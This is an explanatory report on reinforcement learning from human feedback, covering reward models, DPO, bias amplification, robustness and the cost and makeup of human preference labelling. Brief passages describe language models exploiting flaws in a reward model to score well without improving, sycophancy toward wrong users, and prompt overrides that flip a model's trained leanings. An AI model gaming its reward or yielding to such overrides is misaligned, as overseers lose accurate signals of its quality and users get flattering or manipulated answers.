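# Why large language models stay biased, brittle and costly to align with human feedback

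## How models are trained on feedback, and what bias and robustness mean here

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a large body of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens at this stage (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). The resulting base model continues documents well but answers people unreliably. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn it into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

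The method became famous through InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworked version of GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). But InstructGPT did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two standard tests of social bias.

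Feedback training made language models usable, but it left some problems unsolved from the start. The claim here is that models trained this way stay biased, that their good behaviour breaks down easily, and that the feedback remains expensive, all for reasons that can be traced to particular steps in the process. Judging that claim requires some familiarity with those steps.

### One prompt, from base model to trained model

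*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" as its running example. The question comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models.

A base model given a quiz question may answer it or may add more quiz questions, since text on the internet often runs that way. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model with the full course of later training, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped.

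Supervised fine-tuning is the first step after the base model. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token objective as before. InstructGPT's set held about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3's held about a million examples, most of them machine-written, according to Lambert. A good answer to the South African question is easy to supply, but a request that depends on tone or tact may have no single correct answer to imitate, and somebody has to write each example. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is the practical reason for the next step.

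A language model draws its answers at random according to its probabilities, so a developer can ask twice and get two different answers. An annotator reads both and picks one. In the PRISM example the first answer was just "Jacob Zuma", from the model Flan-T5-XXL. The second, from GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second. (Here the two answers came from two unrelated models. In InstructGPT's case most of them came from the fine-tuned model itself, which makes the feedback on-policy: it concerns answers that the model in training would actually give.)

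These two answers form one preference pair. The second has the right name and is also longer and more cautious. Any of these differences could have decided the choice, and the label doesn't show which one did.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one from the previous step, and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They train it on thousands of such pairs until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher number. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000, with no human labels, for this final stage. The reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgements in this stage, even for answers unlike any the annotators compared.

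### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model needs some rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It turns any number into a probability, and a difference of zero gives one half. Solving for the score difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and the difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. For a 90:10 split, the difference is ln 9, about 2.2.

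The predicted choices depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 0.41 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 100.41 and 100, so a single score means nothing on its own. The comparisons also don't determine how the scores of answers to one prompt relate to the scores of answers to another.

Training minimises −ln P, averaged over all the pairs, where P is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice. With 100 labels on one pair, split 60:40, this average is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by 0.41, because a wider gap reduces the loss on the 60 labels by less than it increases the loss on the 40. If the pair has only one label, no such balance exists, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The gap stays limited because the same parameters have to serve every other pair in the dataset, and because developers usually go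 through the data only once, which Lambert describes as standard practice against overfitting. The score of any one answer therefore depends heavily on features it shares with other answers, and these can be length or caution as easily as accuracy.

### What the optimisation aims at

The last step has a precise goal. The developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

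Here x is a prompt and y is an answer that the model writes to it. π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts and the answers that π gives. Training starts from the reference model π_ref, which is usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging ln(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts more weight on answers that were improbable under π_ref. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalised, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

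Training penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without this penalty, the language model would find answers that score well because of some flaw in the reward model but are no better.

For this objective there is an exact ideal solution, which Zeng and colleagues set out:

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

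The new probability of an answer is the probability the reference model gave it, multiplied by an exponential factor that grows with the score and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) because there are too many possible answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows around 10 to the power of 102 strings of just twenty tokens. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, sample answers and adjust the model in small steps, and the resulting models match the solution only roughly.

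The solution is still worth having, and it is easiest to read as a ratio between two answers, where Z(x) cancels:

π_new(A) / π_new(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, annotators prefer A by 60:40, and β is 1. The exponential factor is then 1.5, so the trained model also gives A and B in the ratio 60:40. A smaller β makes the factor larger, so a mild preference among annotators can become a strong one in the model. If the annotators are evenly split, the gap is zero and the factor is 1 for any β, so the reference model's odds do not change, and a 90:10 lean towards A stays 90:10. An answer with zero probability in the reference model also stays at zero, because the formula only reweights answers the model could already produce.

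### Other routes from feedback to behaviour

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the ratio formula to express the score gap between two answers as β times the difference between their values of ln(π/π_ref). Developers compute the gap implied by the language model and its reference model for each preference pair, put it into the Bradley-Terry loss, and train the language model directly on those pairs, without a separate reward model.

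A developer can also align a language model without changing its weights. In best-of-N, the model draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires a reward model, and therefore labels, but no reinforcement learning, and each reply takes as much computation as generating and scoring N answers. In-context alignment needs no training on preferences, because the developer steers the model with instructions and worked examples in the prompt. In an early test, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, with and without a prompt containing examples of instruction-following. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when GPT-3 lacked this prompt and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had it. A good prompt therefore recovered part of the gain from training, at least with the base model of that time.

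Developers have since added much to the 2022 recipe. Lambert describes a move from human towards synthetic data, including AI feedback, in which a language model provides preference labels or scores in place of a person. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

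Human choices are still part of training. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists material from human trainers among its sources. None of these documents gives the proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's manner comes from people and how much from other models. Automatic checks can verify a sum but are of little help in judging whether an answer is tactful or fair to both sides of a political question. For that, developers still depend on human judgement or a model's imitation of it.

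### A bias that grows and a bias that stays

Bias here means a systematic tendency in a model's answers that their quality does not justify. Examples include a tendency toward long answers or bold type, stereotypes, political slant, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. The important distinction is between biases that training strengthens and those it only fails to remove.

The idea of bias amplification comes from image recognition. Classifiers can link an activity with a gender more strongly than their training images do, and the size of the effect varies with model size, the amount of data and the length of training, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define amplification numerically for language models. They took American survey questions on which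 two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and built training sets in which a chosen share p of the examples followed the first group. After training, they counted how often the model sided with each group. The agreement score is the first group's share of those matches, and the amplification score is how far the agreement score overshoots p, away from one half. If 70% of the examples follow the Democrats and the trained model sides with them in 85% of its matches, the amplification is 0.15, out of a possible 0.30.

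All three of their base models, with seven to eight billion parameters each, amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. This happened with supervised fine-tuning alone and with every combination of later methods, so amplification isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Training sequences that ended with supervised fine-tuning or DPO amplified the imbalance more than those ending in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several sampled answers against each other. The effect persisted when measured over the full distribution of answers instead of only the most probable one, but it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. These were small models picking options in a survey, so it would be rash to assume that effects of the same size occur in a deployed assistant.

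Amplification can be measured against the model before training as well as against the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows sample answers from two models before and after DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model. The answers after DPO are longer and have more bold text and paragraph breaks. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. A model that starts with a 90:10 lean, trains on 60:40 data and ends at 75:25 has a stronger lean than its data but a weaker one than it started with. A claim that training amplified a bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

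The other case is persistence, where the starting model already had the lean and training left it roughly unchanged. InstructGPT's flat results on the two social bias tests look like persistence. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B political leanings, from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then trained each one further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought all eleven back to the middle. DPO on balanced data changed their leanings little, and pulling the extreme models back required data with a clear majority of opinions from the other side.

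The ratio formula predicts this. Training on balanced comparisons produces a score gap of about zero, which preserves the reference model's odds. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, copies the proportions of its data, so balanced data pulls the model towards 50:50. Whether balanced data removes an existing bias therefore depends on the training method.

### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness means the intended behaviour holds when conditions change, which can happen in at least three ways. The wording or context can change when the user rephrases the question, mentions an opinion, or pastes in a document that contains instructions. The subject can change to something the training examples did not cover. The model itself can change when somebody trains it further for another purpose.

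A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single figure for robustness would mislead. In the same survey experiments, the models picked up the lean of the corpus on questions outside the training data, though more weakly, and the effect levelled off once the mixture was more lopsided than about 70:30. The researchers also tried to dislodge the leanings after training, either by changing the context with an override at answering time or by changing the weights with further fine-tuning. Among Llama versions that were neutral after each of two stages, the override flipped 58% of answers and fine-tuning flipped 27%. Among those that leaned Republican after both stages, the override flipped 2% and fine-tuning flipped 20%.

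In that comparison, the more stable models were the biased ones. Stability is good only when the developer wanted the stable behaviour, since a bias can also be stable and persist through every attempt to remove it.

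## What human feedback costs to collect

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, and sometimes at over $10 per prompt. A label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Human labels vary widely in price because some take much more work than others. An annotator might skim two short answers and click on one, while a software engineer might read two programs, look up a library function and write a paragraph on the faults of each.

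### What goes into one label

Writing prompts adds to the cost of collecting human feedback. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that its annotators wrote each prompt themselves, read two answers to it, chose the better one, and marked on a four-step scale how much better it was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, instead took its prompts from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, which saves money. But prompts written for older models are less suited to newer ones. One of the collections ends in April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that people then asked for simpler things because they expected less of chatbots.

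The two answers an annotator compares cost little to generate, but somebody still has to keep the models running for the annotators and settle who may use the output. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models, and NVIDIA needed a separate agreement with the French company Mistral for two of those models.

Annotators spend most of their time reading and judging. The average comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference included about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, so an annotator had to read some 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, before choosing between them. The equivalent total in HelpSteer2, the same team's previous dataset, was about 3,700 characters. As people give chatbots longer tasks, each comparison takes longer to read and costs more to label.

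Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators also had to write at least 110 words for each comparison of two answers. They had to rate each answer on five scales, justify each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, and explain their final preference in another 10 to 50. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model.

One opinion per pair is rarely enough, because labellers often disagree. In the first HelpSteer dataset, one person rated each answer. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, used three people, and added two more when the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart on a five-point scale, for an average of 3.41 annotators per sample. The vendor then put every annotation through at least two human reviews. The vendor and the researchers together excluded about half of the annotations. If the buyer also pays for the rejected work, directly or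 through a higher price, each remaining annotation costs about twice what it would if none were rejected.

The last component of the cost is expertise. For HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers of science questions needed a relevant degree, labellers of code needed work experience in software engineering, and labellers of other languages needed fluency. More than 6,400 people took part, compared with 40 contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Each of the 40,476 published pairs had three to five annotators, which makes 121,000 to 202,000 labels in total, or about 19 to 32 per person. Counting the pairs that the team discarded would raise that average, but the vendors still had to find and screen many people for a modest amount of work from each.

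Lambert expects the cost of human labour to stay roughly constant while models get cheaper. That may well be true for an hour of the same person's time, but developers keep needing people with more expertise. In Goldman's *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (2024), the head of an AI start-up described a move within a couple of years from data at "middle-school" level to data that only experts could supply. Another executive complained of needing lawyers as labellers. CareYaya, a company that was building a training tool for dementia carers, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers. These are complaints from buyers rather than systematic price data, but they fit the entry requirements that NVIDIA set at about the same time.

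### Half a million dollars in six weeks

Developers usually buy labels through companies such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the annotators. The buying process Lambert describes is very different from ordering a finished dataset.

Vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new buyer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data, which helps explain why outsiders see so little of it.

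Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, usually a long document full of corner cases. Buyers have to book work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, because the vendor schedules its workers much as a laboratory schedules the use of its chips. A buyer that realises late that its model isn't ready can't simply postpone the labelling by a month.

Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The early deliveries help the buyer find misunderstandings in the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. If it doesn't, the remaining batches still arrive, with labels on answers from a model the team no longer trusts.

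A $500,000 contract buys 500,000 labels at $1 each, or 50,000 at $10. The smaller number would cover HelpSteer3-Preference only if each pair had a single label. If the labels arrive in six equal deliveries and the buyer discards half of the first two, it loses a sixth of the data, worth about $83,000, and each label it keeps costs 20% more than the agreed price. HelpSteer2 lost a larger share, half of all its annotations.

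These costs don't include the buyer's own staff, who need a working training and evaluation pipeline before the first delivery so that they can check the data and tell the vendor what to change. While collecting example answers for supervised fine-tuning, Meta found that data from different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

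### Why developers have to keep buying

Labels lose some of their value as soon as the model improves, which makes the cost of collecting them harder to justify as a long-term investment.

The reward model learns from comparisons between particular answers. If those answers come from an early version of the assistant that often misses the point of a question, the reward model learns to tell relevant answers from irrelevant ones. After a round of training, nearly every answer is relevant, and the reward model has to judge which of two relevant answers is more accurate or better explained. The old labels contain little information about that. The reward model still scores every answer, but the scores may now be badly wrong, and the next round of training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly.

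Labelling is a running cost because RLHF needs on-policy data, meaning preferences on answers from the current model. Meta's work on Llama 2 is the best-documented example. Its annotators delivered comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the company trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before each new round, it collected preferences on answers from the latest versions, since a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on.

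Lambert points out that example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't go out of date in this way, because developers train a base model on them directly. Meta stopped buying them after 27,540, having found that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as the ones annotators wrote, and moved the effort to preference labels.

There is little public evidence on how fast labels go stale, though people confidently repeat the rule that developers need fresh ones. Lambert himself says the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and much of the support for it is that successful developers worked in rounds. Some evidence suggests that older labels remain useful. Meta kept about 1.5 million older comparisons from public datasets in its mixture, many of them on other models' answers or on posts from internet forums, and saw no harm from them. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference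 came from models that were popular in August 2024, and reward models trained on these pairs still achieved leading scores on two benchmarks in 2025. But a benchmark has a fixed set of answers, so it can't show what happens when a language model trains for thousands of steps towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Most likely, old labels keep some general value, and a developer also needs new ones for the answers its current model gives.

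Labels also go out of date as the world changes. An annotator who prefers the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president is right only while he holds office. In its guidelines, NVIDIA excluded questions that needed information from after July 2024 and told annotators to mark down answers that were already out of date by then, unless they included a warning that they might be. Its example was the number of times Spain had won football's European Championship, which changed that month.

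### A budget for a million pairs

The table applies Lambert's two prices to one million pairs and to two datasets whose sizes are public. It assumes each price covers one person's label on one pair, though this is uncertain because Lambert gives his higher figure per prompt.

| Dataset | Pairs | One label each, at $1 | One label each, at $10 | Three labels each, at $1 | Three labels each, at $10 |
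|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round example | 1,000,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| Meta's comparisons for *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | $1.4 million | $14.2 million | $4.3 million | $42.5 million |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | $40,000 | $405,000 | $121,000 | $1.2 million |

These are replacement costs at 2026 prices, and neither company's actual bill is public. For Llama 2, the $1 column is almost certainly too low because its annotators also wrote the prompts and the average comparison covered 3.9 turns of conversation. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the three-label columns apply, but they are a minimum because some pairs had five annotators and the table leaves out everything the team discarded. If half of the annotations are discarded, as in HelpSteer2, collecting a million pairs that each keep three labels costs between $6 million and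 $60 million.

Meta's set is 35 times the size of NVIDIA's, and its reward models were still improving with more data when Meta stopped. A smaller buyer has to choose between more pairs and better ones. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose better pairs and collected 10,681 of them. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on them scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 with more than ten times as many comparisons. The result supports paying several people to label each pair, but the extra labels don't explain the whole gain, because HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer and stronger models. The NVIDIA team later stopped using RewardBench because quirks in its questions favoured some models and the best scores were too close to the maximum.

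### Is labelling dearer than computing?

A university group could not afford sixty million dollars, though the sum is minor for a company that spends billions on chips. Even so, Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the leading developers spend more on human data than on the computing that trains their models. They compared the estimated total 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, with the total computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

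The two totals cover different activities. Vendor revenue includes sales to customers outside language modelling, which labelling companies have long had, such as makers of self-driving cars who need people to mark pedestrians and stop signs in photographs. Language model developers also buy much besides preference pairs, such as difficult problems with checked answers. Vendor revenue excludes any annotators whom developers employ themselves. It's hard to say which error is larger, though the sales to other customers seem the more obvious one.

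The computing total greatly understates what it takes to develop a model. Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that they count only each model's final training run, which leaves out failed runs, trial experiments and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies over later periods were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). If the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample resembled these three, a labelling bill of 3.1 times the final runs would be about 0.3 to 0.7 times all research computing. Labelling would still be a large expense, but smaller than computing.

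Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They warn that the 88-fold figure rests largely on Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million at record speed. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's extra $99 million can't explain an 88-fold rise in total spending. The figure looks more like an average of separate companies' growth rates, which is a poor guide to the market as a whole.

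Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume that human labelling costs $100 per example. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using roughly $500,000 of computing. Human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a small project that trained a model to write database queries, spent $360 on computing, against an estimated $60,000 for 600 annotations. Zhu and Kang note that the data would still cost more than the computing if their assumed price were ten times too high. For MiniMax, the two costs are equal at about $3.60 per example. An expert can't write and check a hard problem for that, but a simple preference label can cost that little. For SkyRL-SQL, annotation costs more than computing at any price above $0.60 per example. Its situation is common, because a team that adapts somebody else's model pays nothing for the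 original training, so human labelling can easily become its largest expense.

Across whole companies, however, computing can cost more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The research group Epoch AI examined three developers with usable figures and found this at all of them, according to its *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. It left out OpenAI, whose reported finances are harder to interpret. Computing took about 70% of Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025, 57% of MiniMax's over the first nine months of that year and 62% of Z.ai's over the first six. The Anthropic estimate rests on press reports of projections made near the end of the year, while the two Chinese companies had to publish their accounts before selling shares. Expenses other than computing and staff made up 27% of spending at MiniMax and 15% at Z.ai. Those shares include payments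 to labelling vendors, marketing and every other outside expense.

Labelling could cost MiniMax more than its final training runs, even though computing dominates the company's spending. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research computing over a year, of which 22.6%, or $32 million, was for final runs. The leftover category in its accounts was $86 million over nine months. The share of this that went to human data isn't known outside the company, but if it was 40%, human data cost slightly more than the final runs and still made up only about a ninth of the company's spending.

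Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale has since replaced the estimates with reported numbers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the part for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more. Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, the latter from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, so total operating costs were about $17 billion, and computing made up a little over half. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says Anthropic's computing bill is quadrupling every year. Spending on labelling would have to grow at the same pace to keep its share.

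*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, by Kandpal and Raffel, estimates that paying people to write the training texts of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate is part of an argument about what the writers of books, web pages and code deserve. Developers mostly don't pay this amount, and it has no bearing on the price of human feedback.

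### Who does the labelling, and for what pay

The price a vendor charges for a label covers reviewers, recruiters and profit as well as the labeller's wage. If a comparison under NVIDIA's instructions, with 1,000 words to read and at least 110 to write, takes half an hour, then at $1 per label the labeller could earn at most $2 an hour, even if the vendor kept nothing. At $10 per label, the maximum is $20 an hour. So the low end of Lambert's range can only apply to quick judgements or very low pay, and careful labelling by graduates in rich countries must cost more than $10 per label.

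After ChatGPT's release in 2022, Goldman recalls, OpenAI drew wide criticism for outsourcing labelling to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. Their work helped make the chatbot less toxic, which is a different job from comparing two helpful answers. Critics of the industry also object that such jobs go to the people with the least power to refuse them.

The hourly rate is only one of the conditions that matter to online platform workers. They may spend unpaid hours looking for tasks, or lose their income to a bad rating that they can't contest. According to Wang and colleagues, Translated, the vendor for the non-English part of HelpSteer3-Preference, limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs, which reduces unpaid searching. Its workers don't have to sign away their right to go to court, and they can appeal against bad ratings or disciplinary measures. This account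 comes from a customer of Translated, so it carries less weight than an independent inspection would.

In the same dataset, 57% of the annotators for general questions were in the United States and 17% in Britain. For programming, only 25% were in the United States, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. One plausible reason is that skilled programmers earn lower wages in India and Egypt. Another is that Scale AI had to recruit wherever it could find software engineers willing to do this kind of work.

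## What preference labels record and what they leave out

A standard preference label records only which of two answers an annotator preferred. One prompt in MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 labelled pairs, asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed style and other factors in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. If an annotator picks the short answer, the label doesn't show whether she liked its brevity or its content, whether the choice was close, or whether other people would choose the same way. Annotators disagreed on this pair, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of a split over length.

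Some datasets also record how much better the preferred response was, but a buyer can't assume that "much better" means the same thing from two vendors. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators used a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Scale AI's annotators mostly expressed strong preferences, while the ratings from Translated's annotators clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains people to judge firmly, or that Translated's prompts were easier and the responses differed less.

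### What more labels can average away

Annotators sometimes skim, misread a line of code or click the wrong button. Such random errors can favor either answer, so they tend to cancel out. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three annotators and 94% with five.

Systematic error pushes annotators in the same direction, so collecting more labels can make the majority vote less accurate. If a confident false claim fools 70% of annotators, a majority of three picks the wrong answer 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it almost always.

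In a real disagreement, the annotators want different things and none of them has made a mistake. Collecting more labels measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. A 60:40 split has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 labels and about one point with 10,000.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same score gap for a 60:40 split whether every annotator picks A six times out of ten or 60 annotators always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. A single kind of answer could suit the first group reasonably well, but it would fail a large part of the second.

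### How often annotators agree

Raw agreement rates look better than they are, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, reports that its human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time, and gives 60% to 75% as the range to compare this with. Cohen's κ corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

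A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a raw agreement rate of 60% to 75% corresponds to a κ of only 0.2 to 0.5. The table uses a weighted κ, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings.

| Dataset | Annotators | Task | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, before filtering | 4 per pair | Choose the better answer or a tie | 0.268 |
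| HelpSteer2, before filtering | 3 to 5 per pair | Rate both answers for helpfulness; the difference gives the preference | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, final ratings | the 3 who agreed most | Rate one answer for helpfulness | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, final labels | the 3 who agreed most | Choose the better answer on a six-step scale | 0.890 |

The lower two values are high partly because the team had removed much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues explain that κ for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they kept only the three closest ratings and the vendor checked the work, which included removing annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they also discarded pairs on which even the closest three annotators were more than two steps apart, reasoning that such a task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something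 important. But the filter treats both cases alike, and an annotator with unusual taste can look just like a careless one. The 0.89 is therefore evidence that the remaining labels are consistent, but little evidence of how far people agree in general.

Zhang and colleagues examined the unfiltered labels and, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Three of the researchers read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases. For instance, when a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer was an introduction in the role of the server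 and the other was a database prompt. Errors that some annotators missed or took less seriously contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than mistakes. The percentages are rough, since the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). But errors would have to be much more common than they found to overturn the conclusion.

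A reward model trained in the usual way doesn't reflect disagreement between annotators. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on pairs where annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart on pairs where some annotators clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other. Training on these scores would push a language model toward the higher-scored answer almost as strongly on divisive questions as on settled ones.

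### Who the annotators are

Early preference datasets came from few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an average of almost 1,500 each. The comparisons are all in English, and each prompt had only one annotator, so nobody can tell from the data whether a choice was typical.

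*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each preference rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, sex and ethnicity. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on topics such as religion or abortion, and rated up to four opening answers in each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

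The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall. The smallest Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this could be due to noise or to differences in topic, because random samples of 100 people also gave unstable rankings and participants chose what to discuss. But when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked, in nearly the same words, whether God exists, their preferences still diverged.

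Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting groups of up to 100 participants choose the model with the highest average rating, then checked how other people had rated that model. When only American men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to get a worse model. When only white Americans chose, the whole sample did at least as well as when a representative group chose, but non-white participants did worse, which the overall average did not show. Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of its opening rounds, against at most three rivals.

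A person's country is only a rough guide to what they want, so one annotator can't represent a whole country. For the Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts. Some answers leaned towards secular or traditional values, and others towards self-expression or economic and physical security. Preferences centred on the balanced answers in every country, but a substantial share of people in each country fell into each of the four possible combinations of these values.

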